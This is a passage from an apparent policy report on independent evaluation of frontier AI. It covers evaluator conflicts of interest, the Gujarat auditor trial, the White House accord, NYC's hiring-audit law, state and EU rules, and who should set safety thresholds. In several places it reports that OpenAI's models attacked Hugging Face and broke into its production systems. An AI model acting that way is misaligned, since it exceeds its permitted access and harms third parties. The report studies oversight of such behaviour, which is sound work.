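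The clearest business conflict is Accenture's. In December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic that included plans to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. Anthropic has now also given Accenture the task of testing Claude, its safeguards and its alignment (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). A firm that helps customers adopt a product has a reason to hope the product is safe enough to sell. Accenture appears to fail the condition in the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter that evaluators do no other significant business with a frontier developer. But it knows more than METR and SecureBio about how companies use AI, so its work could still help Anthropic find faults.

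### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Embedded evaluation also depends on employees who are willing to talk. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers amid accusations that they had shared confidential information with METR. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny that they went beyond what their jobs required. They write that the investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was developing its rules as it went along, and that Korbak made every effort to follow the rules in place at the time. Balesni says he was working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable, that board members and senior executives knew about this, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang had access to an executive's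 email for recruitment and asked for that access to be removed. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking to the press.

The accusation would be serious if true. An agreement about access means little if individual employees can decide to hand over more, and a company that can't enforce its rules on secrets will probably admit fewer outsiders. Whether the dismissals were fair depends on what the rules allowed at the time, and the two sides disagree about that.

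For evaluators, the effect on the remaining staff may matter more than who was right about the dismissals. An engineer who has watched three colleagues lose their jobs will hesitate to answer METR's questions, even those they are allowed to answer. The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November. The researchers also asked for clear written rules on what employees may tell outside organisations. Such rules would place little burden on OpenAI and would protect both its secrets and its staff.

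### The Gujarat trial

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes the best experiment on auditor independence, which took place in Gujarat, in western India. The state required certain industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

The trial covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers moved 233 of them, chosen at random, to a new system, while the other 240 continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and a central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee. Independent technicians repeated a random fifth of the pollution readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

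The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles of soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%. A suspicious number of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Auditors who worked in both groups of plants were more truthful under the new rules.

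Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations. If pollution levels followed a bell curve, a cut of that size would move a plant from the 50th percentile of pollution to about the 42nd. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, presumably because the regulator was most likely to punish them.

This is strong evidence that the terms of an audit matter, because plants were randomly assigned to the new system. It does not show which part of the system mattered most, since the researchers introduced nearly all the parts together.

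### What carries over to AI

The finding about auditors who worked in both groups is the most useful for AI. If ordinary auditors become honest when their incentives change, then the incentives METR and Apollo Research face matter more than whether they employ honest people.

The incentives differ in one respect, however. A Gujarat auditor who reported the truth could lose a fee, while Transluce, which takes no payment from OpenAI, could lose the access it needs to do the work. A central pool of money would therefore solve only part of the problem. Somebody other than the developer would also have to choose the evaluators and guarantee that they keep their access.

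Random assignment is harder in AI than it was in Gujarat, where many auditors could do the same job. Only a few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and they specialise. SecureBio, which focuses on biological risks, would be a poor choice to examine a training run for signs of scheming. An independent body could still choose the evaluator for each task, drawing lots when more than one team is qualified.

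Back-checks of AI evaluations would have to cover a larger share of findings than they did in Gujarat. If an auditor there falsified ten readings, there was about an 89% chance that technicians would check at least one of them. An AI evaluator may publish only four main findings. If one is too generous and a second team checks a random fifth of findings, there is an 80% chance that the team will miss it. The second team should therefore review every main finding. It can do this well for findings about a company's records, but it has no equivalent of taking a second chimney reading for findings about a model's hidden tendencies.

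The fall in pollution may be the hardest result to reproduce, because Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator that could shut a plant down. The embedded evaluators of 2026 report to the public and to the company's own leaders, so more truthful reports might have much less effect.

### Ways to pay evaluators

Anthropic acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation. The options differ mainly in who can punish an evaluator for an unwelcome finding.

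| Who pays | Who can punish an unwelcome finding | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer, directly | The developer, by hiring someone else next time | Reproduces the old Gujarat system |
| Donors | Donors, and the developer through access | Money is uncertain, and donors have views and investments of their own |
| The evaluator's other business | The developer, if it is also a business partner | Evaluation may become a way to win other contracts |
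| Government | Ministers, through the budget | Political pressure, and slow hiring |
| A central pool that developers fund | Whoever runs the pool | Developers may refuse to join unless the law requires it |

In 2025 OpenAI said that it offered to pay all its outside assessors, that some declined, and that no payment depended on the results. That last rule helps, but an evaluator who writes a harsh report could still be paid in full and never get another contract.

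Declining payment, as Transluce has done, removes this pressure but may limit how much work evaluators can take on. OpenAI still covers Transluce's computing costs and provides its devices and workspace. This small amount of support seems unlikely to change a finding, but a developer that wanted to slow an evaluation could provide less of it.

A central pool comes closest to what worked in Gujarat, and it need not be expensive. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, which is at least $400 million a year between them. A twentieth of $400 million would give the pool $20 million a year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-3 audit costs several million dollars a year, so the pool could pay for a few of them. The amount of money matters less than the condition that the developers who pay have no say in who receives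 it.

### How to find out whether evaluators have been captured

There are too few frontier developers to run a trial like the one in Gujarat on whole companies, but researchers could randomise incidents instead. A developer would draw 400 incidents at random from its internal logs and split them randomly between two teams. One team would have worked inside the company for a year. The other would come from a central pool and leave when the job was done. Both teams would rate the severity of their incidents on the same scale.

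If the embedded team rated 10% of its incidents as serious and the newcomers rated 25% of theirs, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. It would not necessarily be due to capture, since people who know a company well may correctly recognise that an alarming log is harmless. A panel with no ties to either team would therefore re-rate a sample from both halves, knowing the relevant background but not which team had rated each incident. If the panel agreed with the newcomers' standard, critics such as Edwards would have proof of capture. The case for long placements would be much stronger if it agreed with the embedded team's.

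Redactions need a separate check. A government institute with permission to read the complete reports could compare them with the public versions and say, without revealing any secrets, whether the redactions would mislead a careful reader.

OpenAI's response to unwelcome findings will provide cruder evidence sooner. Apollo plans two public reports, and Transluce will list the access that OpenAI refused. If both publish unwelcome findings and OpenAI then invites them back with broader access, fears of retaliation will look exaggerated. If OpenAI replaces them with friendlier organisations, outsiders will have good reason to discount the replacements' findings.

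## Whether evaluation spreads without a legal duty, and whether a duty makes it real

When Apollo Research objected to the scope of its pilot at OpenAI, it could complain publicly but had no legal recourse. The pilot depends on a voluntary promise, as does most outside evaluation in the United States. AI companies have made such promises to governments since 2023, and New York City has enforced a law on AI audits for about as long, so voluntary promises and legal duties both now have a track record.

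### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The executives were Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. According to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), each company promised to:

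1. Run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into systems.
2. Give an internal team the power to make sure those controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. Bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work as intended.
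4. Have an independent committee of its board oversee this work and receive the reports.

The first commitment falls well short of a broad evaluation. It names some dangerous kinds of misuse and models that break into computers, but not fraud or emotional dependence on a chatbot. Under the third, auditors check only whether the controls do what the company intended. If a company intends to monitor 1% of its internal AI use, an auditor could confirm that it does without assessing whether 1% is enough. The accord also doesn't define independence, so a firm that helped design the controls could later audit them, a conflict of interest that Desai warns about.

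A company that breaks the accord faces no penalty under it. Trump called it "morally binding", and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it. The signatories had already taken or promised some of these steps (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), so not everything they do next can be credited to the accord. Its text leaves open turning the steps into law "over time". Amazon and Microsoft, which both signed an earlier set of White House pledges, are not among the six signatories.

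A White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force asked the president's science advisers to evaluate risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control of models.

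The accord contained no dates, but the companies and the task force agreed on some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives them.

| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
| --- | --- |
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a dated roadmap for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
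| Bring minimum internal standards for the controls into force | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent board committee that checks compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Auditors have no deadline for finishing. The deadlines that do exist are in an odd order, because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards to audit against. Even a basic AAL-1 audit takes a few weeks to a few months, so most board committees that meet in January will have no completed audit to read, though they will be able to confirm that the company has a team, a contract and a document. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says only that companies "will aim" to hold the meeting.

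Still, the dates are an improvement, because in February anyone will be able to ask six companies whether they did five specific things. That was impossible with most earlier pledges.

A second voluntary scheme is harder to check. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (Washington Technology, 2026) reports that earlier drafts suggested 90 days. In September a coalition of organisations asked the administration to publish its framework for reviewing these models (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). While the framework stays private, outsiders have no terms by which to judge the companies or the government.

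### How companies kept earlier pledges

In July 2023 seven companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House, including internal and external red teaming. Eight more joined that September and Apple joined a year later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for public evidence that each company had kept its promises by the end of 2024. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI.

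Companies did best on pledges that also served their own interests. All 16 reported what their models could do, which is also good advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of red teaming that covered all the risks in the pledge, and only they had evidence of sharing non-public information with the government. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting the files that contain their models. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had made public, so some may have strong security that they prefer not to describe.

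The scores don't show that the pledge changed anyone's behaviour. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined two months later averaged 45%, most likely because the companies most inclined to do this work signed first. The White House had not set up a way to monitor the pledges, so two years later researchers had to use blog posts and model cards to work out what the companies had done.

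Companies made more precise pledges at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies, later 20, promised to publish a safety framework setting thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) records. The frameworks were due by the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025).

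METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) shows that by December 2025, ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework for severe risks. The other eight included the French developer Mistral and all three Chinese signatories. IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts neither as a framework for severe risks.

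Twelve out of 20 is a respectable result for a promise with no penalty. When the first of these frameworks appeared in September 2023, no other developer had anything comparable. Unfortunately, the contents of the frameworks are much less impressive. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

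Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, although thresholds were the main point of the Seoul pledge. Companies used words such as "severe" in their frameworks without explaining how to measure severity, and most promised only that they "may consider" drastic steps such as a pause. Some later weakened their commitments without a clear justification. Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, which helped develop the standard they used, and a new field will naturally look bad beside aviation. But a company that matched its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores don't just reflect an impossible standard.

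These scores measure what companies wrote down. A company may test its models carefully despite having a vague framework, or ignore a good one. Vagueness is still a serious fault in a pledge, because nobody can show that the company broke it.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

Laws can also be vague, and even fairly clear ones can fail. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that employers use to screen candidates for jobs and promotions. Employers may use the software only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, and they must post a summary of the results online and notify candidates.

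The main calculation compares selection rates between groups. If a tool recommends 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women for interview, the women's "impact ratio" is 21% divided by 30%, or 0.7. US employment guidelines generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the 0.7 but doesn't require it to fix the tool or stop using it.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

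Nobody can tell how many of the other 373 employers broke the law. The law applies only when a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides in private whether its tool does. An employer that has posted no audit may use no such tool, may believe that its recruiters make the real decisions, or may be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The rule also gives an employer that gets an embarrassing ratio a reason to conclude that the law never applied to it.

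The city did little to check whether companies complied. *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, a review published by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025, found that the city department responsible for the law relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Three-quarters of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline never reached the right department. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

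Small fines don't explain this result. A single violation costs at most $1,500, but each day of illegal use counts as a new one, so an employer could in theory owe more than $500,000 after a year. Employers had little reason to worry about that sum, because no one would investigate until a candidate realized that a tool they couldn't see had been used, knew about the law and got through to the right office.

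### What California, New York State and the EU now require

Newer laws apply to the developers of the most capable models. The EU's AI Act also covers uses of AI that it calls high-risk, such as hiring, credit and education.

| Law | When the duties apply | What it requires on evaluation | Maximum fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Large developers publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model | $1 million per violation |
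| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Much the same, with faster reporting of incidents and a new state oversight office | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 | Developers evaluate models, including by adversarial testing, and assess and reduce systemic risks | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
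| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Mostly from 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 | Providers test systems, manage their risks and monitor them after sale | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

SB 53 turns the Seoul promise into a duty. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework (quoted by METR). The developer still chooses most of the content, and Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. A company that has promised only that it "may consider" a pause can hardly break that promise, so companies' lawyers now have a reason to remove firmer wording. The fine is also small for this industry. Alder, the invented developer that pays $20 million a year for a broad evaluation, would save money by skipping it even if it paid the maximum fine ten times.

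SB 53 doesn't force a developer to let outsiders in. The company must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and how far they were involved in each assessment. The RAISE Act follows the same approach, because New York's governor and legislature agreed to bring it close to California's law when she signed it in December 2025. (California's later laws on auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern who may verify AI systems.)

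The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring evaluation itself as well as a published account of how the company approaches it. Developers can show they comply by signing the code of practice, which calls for independent external evaluation of the most capable models. The code exempts a model that is about as safe as one already assessed, and a developer that has searched for a qualified evaluator and not found one. The second exception could be important because few evaluators are available. The EU's AI Office can also demand information and evaluate a model itself.

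At least one company, Mistral, had still not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul, but it must give one to the AI Office because it signed the code in 2025. The public may not see what companies submit, however. The office has had the power to fine these developers only since August 2026, so there is hardly any record of enforcement to judge.

EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses by 16 months, and those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices until August 2028, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The rules would make testing routine for tools such as hiring software, where it is now rare. Once they apply, most providers outside biometrics will be allowed to assess their own systems.

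### Three proposals in Congress

The United States has no comparable federal law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals as they stood on 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. All three would leave stronger state laws in force.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least demanding on standards, since the revised version contains no binding federal ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This resembles drug approval, but for the most capable models the regulator would need evidence about safeguards as well as clean test results.

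The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Unlike Apollo Research at OpenAI, they would have a legal right to be there. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would not begin until the middle of 2028.

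None of the three looks close to passing. Duball reported in September that Trump still opposed federal legislation and that House Speaker Mike Johnson considered an earlier set of congressional proposals obsolete.

### How other industries made testing routine

Drugs, cars and company accounts all went through a long period in which testing was optional.

| Practice | When the law required it | What came before |
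| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety tests for new drugs (US) | 1938 | A poisonous medicine in 1937, and five years of debate on a bill |
| Trials showing that a drug works (US) | 1962 | The thalidomide disaster, and three years of Senate hearings |
| Federal safety standards for cars (US) | 1966 | Rising deaths, a bestselling book and a scandal at General Motors |
| Audited company accounts (UK) | 1844, dropped in 1856, restored in 1900 | Company frauds, then decades of voluntary audits |
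| Audited accounts for companies selling shares to the public (US) | 1933 and 1934 | The 1929 crash, after most large companies had already adopted audits |

In 1937 a Tennessee company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison. The company had checked the mixture's flavour but not its toxicity, and more than 100 people died. No law required a safety test. Federal inspectors could seize the medicine only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the following June.

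The United States didn't require companies to prove that their drugs worked until 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in other countries. Under the new requirement, the Food and Drug Administration had experts review drugs it had approved on safety grounds alone, and by 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Doctors had prescribed some of these for decades, so market pressure probably wouldn't have removed them.

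No single disaster led to the US car safety law. About 50,000 people a year were dying on American roads when Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in November 1965. The following March, General Motors admitted that it had hired detectives to investigate him, and Congress passed the law that September. Carmakers certify their own vehicles under the law, but the government buys and tests cars and can order a recall.

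Europe's best-known crash tests are run by Euro NCAP, a consumer programme supported by several governments. It published its first ratings in 1997, and no law required a carmaker to earn a good one. A Volvo earned four stars for protecting its occupants five months after manufacturers complained that no car ever could. Buyers could understand a star rating, every car took the same test, and carmakers couldn't keep bad results out of the newspapers.

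Financial audit is the best precedent for voluntary evaluation. Britain made audits compulsory for many companies in 1844, but the auditor could be a shareholder with no training, and Parliament dropped the duty 12 years later. Audits continued to spread because investors and lenders wanted them, and Parliament restored the duty in 1900. The economist George Benston found that about 82% of companies on the New York Stock Exchange already had outside auditors in 1926, several years before Congress required them. Those audits were not reliably good, and the legal requirement did not change that. Less than eight months after Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a public body to inspect auditors.

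### Whether disaster was necessary

The drug laws probably needed a shock to pass. In both cases, a reformer had spent years on a bill that opponents had stalled or weakened, and the deaths broke the deadlock. Company audits and European crash ratings spread without a comparable shock because the people at risk could refuse to buy. An investor who distrusts a company's accounts can keep his money, but a patient in 1937 had no way to judge what was in a bottle of medicine.

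Three industries are too few to support a general rule, and testing became routine in all three, so they leave out disasters that led to an inquiry and nothing else. The cases do suggest that having a bill ready helps. Congress acted within a year of the elixir deaths partly because it had been debating the details since 1933.

AI already had a shock of sorts when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. About two months later, six companies signed the accord. After a worse incident, legislators could turn to the three proposals now in Congress, so the details of those proposals deserve attention now. Legislators acting in a hurry may not have time to fix them.

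### When pledges work and when laws produce only paper

Pledges have worked best when they required one visible, inexpensive step by a fixed date. The Seoul frameworks fit that description, as does hiring an auditor by 31 December. Pledges have worked badly when the work was expensive, hard to see from outside or likely to delay a product. Broad evaluation is all three, so most of the six companies will probably meet the accord's first deadlines and then differ widely in how much they let the auditor examine.

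With something like a star rating, customers could change this for the risks they bear themselves. For harm to outsiders, a legal duty is probably necessary but clearly not enough.

Local Law 144 failed because employers decided whether it applied to them and because almost nobody checked. Federal agencies could similarly escape their testing rules by relabelling a system as not high-impact. In Gujarat, all the plants in the trial had the same legal duty, but auditors reported much more truthfully where researchers changed who chose, paid and checked them. If a government passes a duty but lets organisations decide whether it applies to them, or doesn't have auditors independently chosen, paid and checked, it should expect paperwork rather than real evaluation.

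By this measure SB 53 is fairly weak, because developers write their own standard. The EU's rules for general-purpose models are stronger on paper, because a regulator can inspect models and impose substantial fines. It's unclear whether the AI Office has the staff and political backing to use those powers, and the delay to the rules on high-risk uses isn't encouraging.

New York City could test how much enforcement matters at modest cost. It could pick 1,000 large employers and write to a random 500 of them, announcing that inspectors will ask within six months which hiring tools they use and how. If 40% of those employers posted audits while the 500 that got no letter stayed near 5%, lack of inspection was the main problem. The city should then test a sample of the tools itself. If the audits appeared but the tools treated candidates no more fairly than before, enforcing the duty to publish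 would not be enough, and the law would also need to limit which results are acceptable.

There are too few frontier developers for such a trial, but comparing the accord with the EU code could help show whether a duty matters. The code requires signatories to assess the risk that a model manipulates people on a large scale, and the accord doesn't mention this risk. In December 2025, only two of the 12 frameworks that METR compared, Google DeepMind's and Nvidia's, covered manipulation. If most developers that signed the code are running serious tests for manipulation by the end of 2027, the duty will be the most likely reason. If they test thoroughly for cyberattacks and biological weapons, which both documents cover, but write only a few paragraphs on manipulation, the law will have added little to what companies were already willing to do.

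The accord needs a stricter test than whether companies meet its deadlines. By the end of 2027, each of the six companies should be able to name a completed outside audit and a change it made as a result, such as delaying a release or adding a safeguard. If four or five can do so without a law, sceptics of voluntary evaluation will have to revise their view. If all six have hired auditors but none has published a finding that hurt its interests, Congress will have little reason to wait for a third round of pledges.

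## Who sets the standard and what counts as passing

The six companies that signed the White House accord have promised to engage outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Those auditors will need a standard to check the companies against, but there is none that companies, governments and evaluators all accept. To write one, these groups would have to agree on which risks to test for, how to test for them, what result is unacceptable, and who decides. By late 2026 they agreed fairly well on the worst risks and on general methods, but had barely begun to agree on what result should stop a release.

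### Which risks to test

Agreement is widest on catastrophic misuse. Nearly all developers' published safety frameworks cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, as do the EU's code of practice, California's SB 53 and the White House accord. Most of these documents also deal in some way with models that act against their operators' wishes.

There is much less agreement about harm to society. In May 2026, California opened an online consultation on AI to all its residents. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) reports the strongest support for holding companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how AI can be used safely. One participant suggested testing models for bias before release. Participants volunteered, so they may not be typical Californians, but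 they asked for things that developers' frameworks mostly leave out.

Legislators have sometimes agreed more easily on social harms than on catastrophic risks. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, describe SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September. It is the only US law that makes operators of companion chatbots assess the risks to child users and submit to independent child safety audits. California does not require outside audits of models that might help somebody build a weapon. Families had already come forward with stories of harm from chatbots, which probably made SB 1119 easier to pass.

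### By what method

Experts agree that developers should test their models and let outsiders test them too. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 experts from leading developers, universities and civil society about 50 safety practices. Of the 51 who replied, 98% agreed at least somewhat that developers should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities, use red teaming and accept third-party audits. The survey is three years old, and it described each practice in about a sentence, so people who favoured "third-party audits" could have had in mind anything from three weeks of sending prompts to three years inside the company.

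The Singapore Consensus is the broadest statement by researchers on the subject, with contributors from both the United States and China. The 2025 edition divides research priorities into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. Agreement between rivals on what needs research is useful, but it doesn't give regulators a test to adopt.

In joint exercises in 2024 and 2025, members of an international network of government institutes ran the same tests in several languages and compared their results. They found that small choices, such as how to translate a prompt or how far to trust an AI grader, could change the results. A standard would have to specify these choices, and somebody would have to revise them as models changed.

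### What result is unacceptable

Some older industries put a number on the risk they will tolerate. Under US aviation guidance, a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. The US nuclear regulator uses a goal of less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years of running a reactor. Engineers can estimate whether a design meets such a target, but they can't derive the target from engineering, because someone has to decide how much risk the public should bear.

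Frontier developers mostly define their thresholds in words rather than numbers, which is one reason Stelling and colleagues scored their frameworks so poorly. Even for the same danger, companies' thresholds differ in ways that could change a decision. The table compares the biological weapons thresholds in the safety policies that OpenAI and Anthropic were using in mid-2025.

| | OpenAI's "High" threshold | Anthropic's "CBRN-3" threshold |
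| --- | --- | --- |
| Who receives the help | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree |
| How much help | "Meaningful" help compared with the tools available in 2021 | Enough to help "significantly" |
| What the help is for | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | Creating or obtaining a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and deploying it |

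Suppose that novices complete 10% of the hard steps with the tools of 2021, 20% with everything online today, and 30% with a new model. The model triples their success relative to the 2021 baseline, but raises it by only half relative to today's. A company that compares each new model with the latest tools could keep finding small increases while the total increase since 2021 kept growing. The companies' thresholds also differ. A model that helps people grow a pathogen but not spread it could cross OpenAI's threshold, while Anthropic could argue that it had not crossed its own.

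Crossing either line obliged the company to strengthen its safeguards against misuse and theft. It did not oblige the company to withhold the model.

In practice the two companies acted more alike than their wording suggests. In May 2025 Anthropic added the stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model had crossed the threshold. In a small trial, people who drew up plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored 63% on average with the model and 25% with only the internet, and Anthropic decided that it could not rule out the danger. Two months later OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Both decisions were cautious, but each company decided for itself how much uncertainty to accept, and a less cautious rival with the same evidence could have released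 the model without the safeguards.

Laws can be just as unclear about what counts. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), it is uncertain whether any incident of the past year met the law's definition, even the attack on Hugging Face, in which a model broke into the company's production systems. If an attack like that might not be reportable, the definition should be revised.

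### Who decides

For now, developers usually set the standard and decide what counts as passing, though their executives have become more willing to let others test their models. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes several proposals from September 2026. OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, which Rubio-Licht describes as requiring developers to embed outside evaluators. Elon Musk wanted four large American developers and a few leading Chinese ones to test one another's models before release. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing a joint standards body.

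The leading companies broadly accept that a developer should not be the only one to test its own models. Whether an outsider should be able to stop a release is much more contentious. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour by themselves. She wants measurement standards, a way to tell affected outsiders about a failed check, a duty to fix what the testers find, and a clear division of responsibilities.

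Two approaches to setting and checking standards now compete in California. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the approach behind SB 53, in which companies design their own ways of managing risk and government bodies verify their claims. It argues that companies hold much of the expertise, and that a law which produces evidence will lead to better laws later. In the other approach, the state writes minimum standards and independent bodies check that companies meet them. This seems better once a company's choices can endanger outsiders, because a government that only verifies claims can end up confirming that a company followed a bad policy. But it requires a government that knows enough to write good standards.

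Few people could write the standard, and they change employers. Since working on the Carnegie report, one contributor has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California Office of Emergency Services, which would enforce some of the rules the state is now considering.

### Five candidates for writing the standard

The candidates differ in authority, speed and exposure to capture by companies or politicians.

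| Candidate | Authority | Speed | Risk of capture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| International and European standards bodies | Voluntary, except where a law gives a standard legal weight | Slow, usually years | Considerable, since large companies can afford to send more experts |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Little, since developers cooperate voluntarily | Fast, often weeks or months | Political, and it needs developers' goodwill |
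| International network of government institutes | None over companies | Moderate, since members must agree | Low from companies, higher from governments protecting their own industry |
| Industry body, as Demis Hassabis proposed | Strong only if the law makes companies join | Potentially fast | High if members write the rules and pay the bills |
| "Auditor of auditors" | Strong over auditors, if a legislature creates it | Slow to set up, then moderate | Moderate, since inspectors may want jobs at the firms they inspect |

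ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, describes how an organisation should manage AI, including how it assigns responsibility and reviews risks. A company can be certified for running this process well, but the standard sets no limit on what the company's models may be capable of.

European standards can have more legal effect, because EU law presumes that a company that follows an approved "harmonised" standard has met the matching legal requirement. In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to produce such standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and the lack of standards was one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses. Frontier models can change a great deal in the time a committee takes to approve one document, so these bodies are better suited to matters that change slowly, such as record-keeping and auditors'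 qualifications.

CAISI can move faster. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has long experience with measurement, and it has tested developers' models before release. But it can't make a developer submit a model, and a new administration can change its priorities, as the Trump administration did in 2025 when it renamed the AI Safety Institute CAISI. CAISI would therefore be well suited to writing and maintaining tests, but poorly placed to decide what counts as passing.

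The international network began in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, the UK, the EU, Japan and Singapore. China is not among them. The network can make a test credible in several countries, which would spare developers from repeating similar work. But its members have industries to protect, so they may find it easier to agree on how to run a test than to declare that one of their own leading companies has failed one.

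Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that the United States lead a standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. The model is attractive because such a body could pay industry salaries and change its tests quickly. But FINRA's power comes from the law, which requires most brokers who deal with the public to join, lets FINRA fine or expel them, and requires a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, to approve most of its rules.

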